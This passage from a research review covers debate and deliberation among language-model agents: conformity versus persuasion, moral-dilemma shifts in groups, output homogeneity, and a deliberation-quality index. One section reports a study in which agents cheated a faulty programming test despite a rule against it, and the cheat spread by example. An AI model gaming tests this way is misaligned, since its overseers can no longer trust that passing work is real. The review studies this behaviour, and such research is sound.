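where δ is the weight that the critique gives the right answer beyond the share p it would get if the critique were no more accurate than the agent's existing belief. Suppose an agent at 3:2 reads five answers, and its critique has a weight of 2, of which 1.6 goes to the right answer instead of 1.2. Then δ is 0.4 and the expected belief rises from 0.6 to about 0.63. The same advantage adds only about 0.02 in the next round, because the agent's weights have grown. A critique that favoured wrong answers would lower the belief in the same way.

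Liu and colleagues also show that voting helps less as debate continues because the agents' answers become more correlated. N agents whose answers have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to roughly N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters, so five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two. In Batra and colleagues' debates among three copies of a model, the copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they revised their answers without communicating. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point in two of the three models, and the result for the third was inconclusive.

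To improve the private critique, Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems. Each model read two of its own attempts, often with different answers, and earned a reward if its next attempt was correct. The training improved the models' accuracy both in debate and when working alone.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, suggest starting debates with more varied answers and having agents state their confidence. They drew ten answers and started the debate from the five that differed most. For Qwen, this raised the chance that at least one starting answer was correct from 79 to 91 per cent. They also trained the model to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 that matched its chance of being correct, and to take the other agents' scores into account. They prove that belief in the correct answer then rises on average, provided that more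 confident answers are more often correct.

Selecting varied starting answers beat a simple vote in 11 of 16 comparisons, and combining variety with confidence did so in all 16, often by only a point or two. The first result is better evidence that reasons matter, because it involved no extra training. If eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are different errors, the varied selection keeps both errors and at most three right answers. Agents that only counted answers would do worse from this start, so those that do better are probably responding to something in the arguments. But where variety arose naturally, it was only very weakly linked to improvement. Across some 26,000 debates, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

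In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) compare the counting model with one by Hu and colleagues, in which debate improves answers if at least one agent starts with a response that clearly fits the truth. Yoa and colleagues see the two models as compatible because each applies under different conditions. But Hu's model requires agents to be able to recognise a good answer when they read it.

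All these improvements depend on some indication of which answers are correct. Liu's and Zhu's training methods get it from an answer key. For moral questions, a developer would have to use human ratings instead, and the copies' consensus would then partly reflect an inherited bias towards the raters' opinions.

### What reading other answers adds

Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 37 per cent of its disputed answers with no input from others. They also measured the added effect of seeing other answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam-style questions. The researchers followed up 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which makes 5,200 pairs of one copy and one question. Each copy then answered these questions again under three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer each time.

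| Condition | Answers changed, disputed questions | Average copy right, disputed questions | Majority right, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Reconsidered alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| Saw the others' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Saw their answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% |

More than half of the answers that changed when a copy saw the others' answers also changed when it reconsidered alone. Of the answers that didn't change alone, 29.3 per cent switched to another copy's answer when the copy saw only the others' answers. This is a better estimate of conformity, but it may still be too high, because a copy that kept its answer once might have changed it if it had reconsidered alone again. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

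Another 487 answers changed only when the copies also saw the reasoning. These changes are the most likely to reflect persuasion, but only 146 corrected an error, while 166 introduced one. Compared with reconsidering alone, sharing reasoning changed the majority vote from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107.

In another test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of the four other copies gave the right answer. Accuracy was 6 per cent when none did, 14 per cent with one, 61 per cent with two and 89 per cent with three. GPT-4o's accuracy therefore seems to rise more steeply with the number of right answers than it would in the counting model, where each extra right answer adds the same amount.

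Bad arguments can persuade a model to adopt a wrong answer. The researchers showed GPT-4o a wrong answer from one other copy of itself, using cases in which it had seemed easy to mislead. It adopted the answer 64 per cent of the time when the answer came alone, 78 per cent when it came with text that resembled reasoning but solved nothing, and 87 per cent when it came with a plausible but mistaken argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 20, 12 and 37 per cent, so empty text doesn't make every model more likely to adopt a wrong answer. Models also differed in how often they changed their answers when working alone, from 12 per cent for DeepSeek to 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus.

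Unanimous errors are common too. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and by the third round they all agreed on a wrong answer to 24 per cent of these. Some of this agreement may be superficial. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) used factual questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying a song's singer before naming the singer's birthplace. After some models gave in to a unanimous majority, their internal states still contained traces of the intermediate answer they had first reached. The traces were clear in one of the four models and fainter in two others. Hiding a model's earlier answer also affected whether it gave in. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89 per cent of questions when its earlier answer was hidden and 8 per cent when it was visible.

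### Human and AI judges

In another form of debate, two models argue opposite sides and a separate judge decides between them. Safety researchers hope this will help people supervise models that know more than they do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true statement about unfamiliar science and technology and another copy argue for a false one. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

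The human judges were right 41 per cent of the time before the debate and 58 per cent after it. When a single model argued for one answer instead, their accuracy barely changed, going from 51 to 49 per cent. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which may be chance, and the small Gemma 3 model fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

The contrast between human and AI judges is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. Most of the AI judges had less room to improve, and the human judges ended only eight percentage points above chance. When the researchers used the system prompt to give AI judges true or false beliefs, the judges' accuracy started near 50 per cent, and debate raised it by 7 points for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a belief assigned by a prompt is also an instruction, so a judge that resists changing it may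 be following the prompt.

Carro and colleagues also let judges discuss the case with one another after the debate. This didn't help the groups of people, whose accuracy was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent after. The accuracy of panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 copies fell from 49 to 44 per cent when they had to reach consensus. A copy in the minority changed its answer 25 per cent of the time when the panel was free to disagree and 54 per cent of the time when the panel was told to agree.

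When the panels could disagree, minority judges who were right gave way 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who were wrong. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas, though the difference was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 per cent. Variety among the judges may therefore help a group recognise a good minority argument.

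*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) adds to the evidence that groups of models agree more readily than groups of people do.

### Agreement that spreads by example

Groups of models can agree even when there is nothing to argue about. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of a model played a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen copies each picked one of ten letters, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points otherwise. A copy remembered only its last five games and didn't know it belonged to a group. The whole group still settled on one letter, in about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested.

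No letter is better than another, so good reasons can't explain the agreement. Yet some letters won much more often than others, even when the model had shown no preference on its first move. In a version with only M and Q, the copies showed a preference once they had some history of play. In one case, after two failed games in which the players had swapped letters, a copy picked M 85 per cent of the time. When every M and Q in that history was reversed, it picked Q only 45 per cent of the time. Ashery and colleagues thus found a bias that doesn't show up in single copies' first choices. Similarly, in a moral debate, single copies might split evenly over a dilemma yet share a leaning that affects their verdicts only after they have read one another's.

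Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that models may only be reproducing what they learned about this well-known game in training. That could explain why the groups converge, but it doesn't easily explain why they settle on one arbitrary letter rather than another.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that behaviour can spread by example even when the instructions forbid it. Agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

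The cheating spread without anyone arguing for it. In one experiment, a message from the cheater endorsing the cheat made no difference. A warning from an honest agent, which named the faulty test and the rule, reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84, so reasons could still influence the agents. Some of the copying may not be conformity, because the teammate's work also showed the others how to pass the test. Approval also mattered, since adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid tested only one kind of rule-breaking, on programming tasks, so the rates may not carry over to moral verdicts.

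Agreement can also depend on the relationship agents are told they have. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that disagreed on an opinion question reached consensus more often when their instructions described good relations between them rather than bad ones.

### Controls for a moral debate

A study of moral debate could use most of these controls without knowing the correct answers. Suppose five copies of a model give first verdicts on whether the woman may give away her brother's pigeons. In separate runs, each copy would then reconsider alone, see only the other verdicts, or see the verdicts with their reasons. Comparing these runs would separate the effects that Sachdeva and van Nuenen combined in their conformity estimates. Another run could attach irrelevant or deliberately weak reasons to the same verdicts. If those reasons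 changed as many verdicts as good ones did, the quality of the argument would probably not explain the consensus.

The counting model also provides a baseline for moral verdicts, because its theorem applies to any answer. If the copies only counted, the share saying "she may", averaged over many debates, would stay the same while agreement grew. Models that follow majorities more steeply, as GPT-4o did, would move towards the verdict that was more common at first. A consistent shift towards the less common verdict would need another explanation, which might be a better argument or a leaning that appears only in discussion. The same test could apply to groups judging whether one person may be harmed to save many.

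Easy moral cases can partly replace an answer key. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) uses uncontroversial disputes that a single model judges correctly when given all the facts, then checks whether a group of agents still judges them correctly after discussion. It also compares each group's majority verdict with the underlying model's direct answer to the same question. The two usually matched, even when the agents started with different evidence and positions.

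## Groups of models judging whether one may be harmed to save many

When identical copies of a model discuss whether someone may harm one person to save several, they tend to be more accepting of the harm than one copy answering alone.

### Two ways of judging a sacrifice

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander on a footbridge can stop it only by pushing a large man into its path, which will kill him. Someone who approves of the push because one death is better than five is making a utilitarian judgment, which is based on the outcome. Someone who condemns it because it breaks the rule against killing an innocent person is making a deontological judgment, which is based on rules.

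In another version, the bystander pulls a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one man. The numbers killed and saved are the same, but people judge the two cases differently. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 65 per cent of participants accepted the sacrifice in the switch case and only 27 per cent in the footbridge case. Psychologists call hands-on harm "personal" and indirect harm "impersonal".

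### Six models, alone and in groups

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, used dilemmas of both kinds to test GPT-4.1 and five open models. In the solo condition, one copy of a model read about a decision, wrote a private argument and rated the decision's moral acceptability from 1 (completely unacceptable) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the decision for six rounds, ending every contribution with a rating. Their instructions were to aim for consensus and to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. Each copy then gave a final rating, which the prompt described as private.

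The researchers summarised the difference between the conditions with a coefficient β on the log-odds scale. For any point k on the rating scale,

odds(rating above k, in a group) = e^β · odds(rating above k, alone).

Across all models and dilemmas, the coefficient β was 0.31. It was 0.59 for personal dilemmas, and there was no significant change for impersonal ones. A coefficient of 0.59 multiplies the odds by about 1.8. For example, if a copy working alone rates a decision 5 or higher 20 per cent of the time (odds of 0.25), a copy in a group would do so about 31 per cent of the time (odds of 0.45).

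Gemma 3 had the largest coefficient, 1.65, which would raise the same 20 per cent to 57 per cent. GPT-4.1 had the smallest, 0.57, and its shift was significant only in groups of three. Across the models, though, groups of three didn't shift reliably more or less than pairs.

A group that accepts harm more readily than its members did alone may still disapprove of it. On personal dilemmas, the six models' average solo ratings ranged from 2.66 (GPT-4.1) to 3.56 (QwQ), all below the neutral point. The tests probably overstate statistical significance, because the analysis accounts for differences between dilemmas but not for the similarity of ratings from the same discussion. However, the coefficient for personal dilemmas is nearly twelve times its standard error, so it would probably remain significant under a stricter test.

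The models shifted less uniformly on a separate set of questions about harm through action and inaction. In groups, Qwen2.5 became less accepting of harmful actions that brought greater benefits, and GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less accepting of harmful inaction. So the claim that every model becomes more utilitarian in a group holds only for personal dilemmas.

### More than an average of views

On personal dilemmas, the models leaned towards disapproving of harming one person to save many when they judged alone, and they disapproved less in groups. If they had only counted one another's verdicts, they would have agreed more, but their average verdict would not have shifted, so discussion seems to have done more than average their views. The shift also went against their original leaning, whereas human groups often strengthen theirs.

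A general drift towards the middle of the scale can't explain the one full discussion that Keshmirian and colleagues print, though it would produce the same result and would also fit the impersonal dilemmas if solo ratings there were already close to neutral. In the dilemma discussed, a wartime doctor who performs deadly experiments orders a parent to hand over one of two children and will take both if the parent refuses. The first copy gave choosing a child a rating of 2, and the second gave it a 3. The next ratings were 4 and 5, and both copies finished at 6. One then gave a private rating of 7.

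A high rating is defensible here, because the chosen child would die either way. But the copies added little to their argument as their ratings rose. In their first turns, both mentioned coercion and the wish to save one child. They later repeated these points, often in the same sentences, added some remarks about "moral resilience" and personal growth, and suggested that an even higher score might be justified. Neither argued at length for a lower one. This is one example and may not be typical.

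Models may raise their ratings more easily in small steps. Wang and Koch showed models arguments for positions at different distances from their own on a seven-point scale. The models moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way toward positions one or two points away, but only 7 to 24 per cent of the way toward positions four or more points away. Two copies of a model that raise their ratings a point at a time might therefore reach a verdict that either would have resisted if the other had proposed it at the start.

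### What the solo condition leaves out

The solo copy gave one answer, while each copy in a group wrote six contributions before its final rating. Longer thought, rather than influence from other copies, could have caused the shift. Keshmirian and colleagues later tested this by having a single model repeatedly criticise and revise its own reasoning, as they describe on a conference poster. According to Papernotes' *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, an unofficial summary of the published paper, the model didn't become significantly more utilitarian. If that is right, extra rounds alone don't explain the shift.

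The self-debate test doesn't control for the instruction to reach a consensus, which only the groups received. The instruction explains why copies would move towards each other, but not why they would settle on a higher rating. It could still contribute if a model that is trying to agree adopts an approving tone towards its partner's argument, and then becomes more approving of the decision they are discussing. An automatic classifier labelled 33 per cent of the groups' arguments as mainly expressing approval, compared with 12 per cent of the solo arguments. Some of that approval is probably courtesy, since the copies in the printed discussion kept thanking each other for their thoughtful analysis. A group told that a divided result was acceptable would make a better comparison.

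The wording of the prompts could matter too, since a few words can change a model's verdict more than six rounds of discussion did. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked single models about the footbridge case in four ways. GPT-4o-mini approved of the push in at most 7 per cent of replies to three of the wordings, but in 92 per cent when asked whether pushing was morally permissible. The reasoning model o3-mini approved in 2 per cent of replies when the prompt only named the dilemma and in 71 per cent when it described the scene.

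The group prompt differed from the solo prompt in several ways, so part of the utilitarian shift might come from the prompt rather than the discussion. In the debates about Reddit disputes, Gemini changed many of its verdicts when told that it was in a debate. Comparing solo ratings with the first speaker's opening rating would show how much of the shift occurred before the discussion.

### Pairs that don't think alike

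The poster gives some evidence that judgements shifted during the discussion itself. Keshmirian and colleagues told some copies to reason by rules and others to reason as utilitarians. Pairs of rule-based copies became more utilitarian between the first round and the joint verdict, by an estimated 0.38, while mixed pairs became less utilitarian, by 0.32. The poster gives no result for pairs of utilitarian copies. If they had also become less utilitarian, the rise among rule-based pairs would look more like a drift towards the middle.

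Pairing different models also seems to matter. Two copies of the same model became more utilitarian than they were alone, with a coefficient of 0.29, whereas pairs of different models became less utilitarian, with a coefficient of −0.30. As in the naming game, identical copies may share a leaning that appears only when they interact, and a partner with different training may counteract it. The evidence for pairs of different-sized models is unclear. The poster lists a coefficient of 1.40, which its labels define as a strong utilitarian shift, but Papernotes describes the same number as a reversal towards rule-based judgment.

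Nobody outside the original team appears to have repeated the main experiment, but *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) already cites the result for groups of three as established.

### Impartial concern and willingness to harm

A person might approve of pushing the man because she cares equally about all six people, or because harming someone doesn't trouble her much. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures these attitudes separately. Its two parts are impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone, including strangers, and instrumental harm, or willingness to harm someone as a means to a greater good. A strict utilitarian scores high on both.

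Approval of sacrifice in dilemmas mostly goes with acceptance of instrumental harm. In *Effects of perspective switching and utilitarian thinking on moral judgments*, healthcare students' approval correlated at 0.41 with instrumental harm and 0.01 with impartial beneficence. Among other students, the correlations were 0.20 with instrumental harm and −0.17 with impartial beneficence. Himmelreich cites research linking such approval to self-centred and even antisocial attitudes, and warns that calling it utilitarian may overstate what the dilemmas measure.

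Keshmirian and colleagues had models, alone and in groups, rate their agreement with the scale's statements. The table gives the coefficients from the July 2025 version of their paper, alongside those for the dilemmas. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Accepting harm in dilemmas | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65* | −0.27 | 3.35* |
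| GPT-4.1 | 0.57* (groups of three only) | −1.15* | 1.67* |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80* | −5.36* | 1.63* |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68* | −0.23 | 1.43* |
| Qwen3 | 1.23* | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| QwQ | 0.69* | −0.77* | 2.61* |

The paper's text contradicts these figures. It reports that impartial beneficence rose significantly in groups when the models were pooled, but five of the six coefficients are negative, including all three significant ones. The columns have the same group-versus-solo label as those for the dilemmas, where a positive number means a higher rating in groups. If the sign means the same here, groups became less impartial and more willing to harm.

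The researchers may have subtracted in the wrong order. If they did so throughout, five models became less willing to harm in principle while accepting more harm in the dilemmas, which is hard to believe. If they did so only for impartial beneficence, support for both instrumental harm and impartial beneficence rose in most models, and the paper's text is right. The figures for instrumental harm are therefore probably correct as printed, but those for impartial beneficence are uncertain. This matters because greater impartiality is the more reassuring of the two explanations for the shift in the paper's abstract.

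Qwen3 doesn't fit either explanation. It had the second-largest shift in the dilemmas but no significant change on either part of the scale.

There is also little evidence that people would interpret the models' instrumental-harm ratings as the researchers do. Human raters scored how utilitarian the reasoning was in a sample of the models' arguments, and their scores correlated with the models' own ratings at 0.58 overall. For instrumental harm, the correlation was −0.39, though this is based on only six arguments.

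### Comparison with human groups

The model experiment follows one on people. *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022), an earlier version of which appears in Keshmirian's thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), reports that groups of four or five people judged dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. Their joint judgments were more utilitarian than either set of private ones. Their private judgments didn't change after the discussion, so people had gone along with a group verdict they didn't necessarily accept. In a second experiment, held online, participants' anxiety fell during the discussion and stayed lower afterwards. The researchers suggest that being in a group reduces the stress of approving of breaking a moral rule.

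Private ratings are a weaker test of whether models accepted the verdict than they are for people. A person can leave the room and reconsider, but each copy gave its private rating with the whole discussion still in its prompt, including its own public ratings. It could easily have repeated those ratings through inertia. Removing the discussion from the prompt would return the copy to the solo condition, because its weights don't change during the discussion.

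Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, looked for the source of the human shift using a statistical model that separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general reluctance to act. Ordinary dilemmas can't separate these, because someone who approves of pushing one person to save five might care a great deal about the five, care little about the norm or simply like to act. The method adds cases in which the norm and the better outcome favour the same choice, and cases in which doing nothing is the better option. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no less sensitive to norms and no less reluctant to act.

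Keshmirian and colleagues gave their models the same kind of questionnaire and concluded that the mechanisms differ from those in people. The evidence for this is weak. When results were pooled across models, the only significant change (p = 0.045) was in cases where acting both respects the norm and brings the better outcome. They attribute this change to greater sensitivity to consequences, which would match the human result, but greater respect for norms or less reluctance to act would have the same effect in those cases.

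The signs are also inconsistent in the results for individual models, where the paper describes coefficients of both 0.43 for GPT-4.1 and −0.87 for Llama 3.3 as shifts towards utilitarian judgment. The descriptions of the models changed between versions. The July 2025 paper presents GPT-4.1 as a rule-follower that makes exceptions when the benefit is large, while the poster calls its profile impartial and utilitarian. The published abstract refers more cautiously to "diverse profiles".

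The groups' ratings shifted only on personal dilemmas, which suggests that the groups became less averse to direct harm. In the poster's example, a doctor kills a patient who plans to infect others with a deadly disease, either by poisoning him (personal) or by pressing an override that ends his life (impersonal). The consequences are the same, so greater attention to them should raise both ratings. However, ratings of impersonal dilemmas may have had less room to rise. When Himmelreich described the switch case or asked whether pulling the switch was permissible, all four OpenAI models approved in at least 94 per cent of replies.

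Human groups don't always become more utilitarian. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, a study of people in what it calls an interdependent culture, 53 per cent of initial intuitive judgments were utilitarian. The share fell to 44 per cent after individual deliberation and to 37 per cent after group discussion. In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, adults chose inaction more often in groups than alone, while adolescents' choices were much the same in both.

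The direction in which human groups shift therefore probably depends on who is in the group and how the discussion runs. All six models shifted the same way on personal dilemmas, a more uniform result than studies of people have found. But three of the six are Alibaba's Qwen models, and every group consisted of copies of a single model, so the uniformity may come more from shared training than from anything general about moral discussion.

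## Groups of models compared with citizens' assemblies

The six models may have all shifted the same way on personal dilemmas because of shared training. This explanation is more plausible if different models already give similar answers before any discussion, and if people's answers to the same questions vary more. The closest human comparison for a group of models is the citizens' assembly, in which members of the public, usually chosen at random, discuss a policy question and recommend what to do.

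### How alike models are before they talk

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as writing a motto or a product description. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model. To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common.

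When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions, and the answers formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

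*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with 15 newer models and eleven additional topics. The two-dimensional plots captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation in their data. Three clustering methods applied to the fuller data nearly always found more than two groups, and one found 22 to 41 per topic. Time, the original topic, was among the least varied of the twelve, so it made homogeneity look worse than a typical topic would have.

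The answers formed many clusters, but one idea dominated and the many others were rare. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent; some answers used several metaphors. In a set of answers from 43 of the original study's models, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. For this topic, the correction makes the models look more alike in one respect, because the second large group mostly disappears.

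The more important criticism is that a similarity of 0.8 should not be judged against a baseline of 0.1, because two answers to the same request share a language, a subject and usually a length and style, even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief who steals hours. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs answering the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share in the stricter comparison, so some homogeneity remains.

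This remaining effect is mostly evidence that one model repeats itself. The 61 per cent is for answers from the same model, whereas Schaeffer's pairs came from a pool of 43 models. The averages for two different models range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the lower figure is about what different ideas produce anyway. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is also worded more cautiously than the version Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It describes the unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

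Neither study compared the models with people. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, so a group of people might favour it just as strongly. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced answers but didn't use it as a baseline, because they suspected that most submissions came from language models.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 open-weight models 390 prompts, in 13 languages, from a chatbot-training collection that included answers written by volunteers.

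| Source of two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Two models' answers were more alike than two people's in twelve of the thirteen languages. The exception was Basque, which the models handled poorly. In general, the better a model translated into a language, the less its answers in that language varied compared with people's. If that pattern holds elsewhere, more capable models won't necessarily give more varied answers.

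The comparison between different models and different people is the one that matters for mixed groups, but it is less reliable than the comparison within a model. Each prompt had only about three human answers, and the models' answers were about four times as long. Davey and colleagues showed that length and the choice of embedding model don't explain why one model's answers are so alike, but they didn't repeat those checks for pairs of different models. Models from different developers probably do give more similar answers than different people do, but the difference is probably smaller than the first similarity scores suggested.

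### Adding variety with personas

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) covers topics closer to moral views than metaphors and mottos are. Yao asked seven models 100 opinion questions on subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. A program extracted each separate opinion from the answers, and Yao then measured the average distance between opinions and the number of distinct kinds.

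The personas ranged from a single sentence, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", to a profile with a life story of about 150 words. The single sentence provided most of the gain in variety on most models. Adding a name, age, race and location didn't reliably increase variety and reduced it on three models. More personas widened the range of opinions more than describing each one in more detail did.

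Raising the temperature or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with reworded requests. Asking for startling imagery, for example, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 to about 35 per cent. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and much of the extra variety may therefore have been in the wording.

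Discussion removed much of the variety that personas had added. Detailed personas increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46 per cent when copies answered once on their own, by 82 per cent when each copy answered two follow-up questions alone, and by only 15 per cent when five copies discussed the question for three rounds. The discussions used five personas and the other conditions used twenty, but Yao found that going from five to twenty made little difference to these measures. Instructions to seek disagreement didn't increase the average distance between opinions. Yao had no human answers to the same questions, so the study can't show whether a focus group would have lost as much variety.

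### An index of shared reasoning

To compare a discussion among models with a citizens' assembly, researchers need a way to measure the quality of a discussion when nobody knows the right answer. Measuring agreement alone isn't enough, because a group can agree out of conformity. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) proposes the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which measures how closely people's agreement on reasons matches their agreement on preferences.

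Participants fill in the same survey before and after the discussion. They first sort 20 to 40 statements, called considerations, by how much they agree with each. They then rank policies, usually fewer than ten. One case was a citizens' jury on a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. Its considerations included the claims that erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs and that the road gave quick access to remote areas. The policies ranged from closing the road to paving it.

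For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their considerations and another between their policy rankings. Each correlation runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. A pair is consistent if its two correlations are equal, so two people who disagree about everything can be consistent, with −1 on both.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, prints the index for a whole group as

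DRI = 1 − (2 / n_p) · Σ |ρ(C_i, C_j) − ρ(P_i, P_j)|,

where C_i and P_i are person i's considerations and policy preferences, ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, and the sum covers all n_p pairs. In other words, the index is 1 minus twice the average gap between a pair's two correlations.

Suppose three people are discussing a road like the one in the Daintree. All three rank closing it first, repairing the worst spots second, leaving it alone third and paving it last, but for different reasons. The table shows how they order four statements, with 4 for the one they agree with most.

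| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road is damaging the reef | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Repairs cost too much | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| The road brings too many tourists | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| The road is dangerous to drive | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With four statements, Spearman's correlation is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. Ana's and Ben's ranks differ by 3, 1, 1 and 1, so the squares add up to 12 and the correlation is −0.2. Ben and Cleo also have a correlation of −0.2, and Ana and Cleo have −0.6. All three rank the policies identically, so the policy correlation for each pair is 1. The gaps between the two correlations are therefore 1.2, 1.2 and 1.6, with an average of 1.33. The DRI is 1 − 2 × 1.33, or −1.67, which is a very low score for a group that agrees on what to do.

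### Checking the scale

The score is also below −1, which Flechtner gives as the minimum. Two correlations can differ by as much as 2, so a pair of people could score −3 under the printed formula. Either the formula's factor of 2 or the stated minimum must be wrong.

Niemeyer and colleagues' description suggests that the mistake is in the minimum. They plot each pair's two correlations against each other and measure the distance from the diagonal, where the two are equal. They report that a random pattern gives a DRI close to 0. If people sorted 30 statements and ranked five policies at random, the average gap between a pair's correlations would be about 0.43. The printed formula would then give a DRI of about 0.15. Without the factor of 2, it would give 0.57, much too high for a random pattern.

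The mistake should not affect the comparison between models and people, provided that Flechtner used the same formula for both. The choice of formula does matter when comparing a study's scores with other published ones. The software package for the index, *deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026), provides both an original and an adjusted formula and uses the adjusted one by default.

### What a high or low score means

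In the road example, people agree for different reasons, as in Rawls's overlapping consensus. Rawls considered this a respectable basis for living together, but such agreement lowers the DRI. Niemeyer and colleagues want participants to reach a shared understanding of which considerations matter and what follows from them, rather than consensus on the policy.

The index does seem to respond to discussion among people. In the Daintree jury it rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before the discussion, the jurors agreed more about the considerations than about the policies, which Niemeyer and colleagues attribute to misleading campaigns on both sides. *How Deliberation Happens* reports that the index improved in 16 of 19 forums, and that a control group in Uppsala that took the survey twice without deliberating showed no substantial improvement.

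Niemeyer and colleagues also argue that conformity should lower the DRI, because people who give in to a group adopt its preferred policy without its reasons. They add that participants answer in private and so gain nothing socially by conforming. Both arguments are weaker for models. A model completes the second survey with the whole discussion in its prompt and can copy the reasons as easily as the policy. Five identical models that gave the same answers would also score 1, even without any discussion. A high DRI is therefore better evidence of shared reasoning in a group whose members differed at the start.

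### Five models in an assembly

Flechtner's comparison uses the surveys from twelve real assemblies, on subjects including climate policy, health care, bioethics and urban planning. In each run, five models filled in the survey, discussed the topic for two rounds in random order, and filled it in again. The second time, each model received the transcript and its earlier answers, with a request to update those answers.

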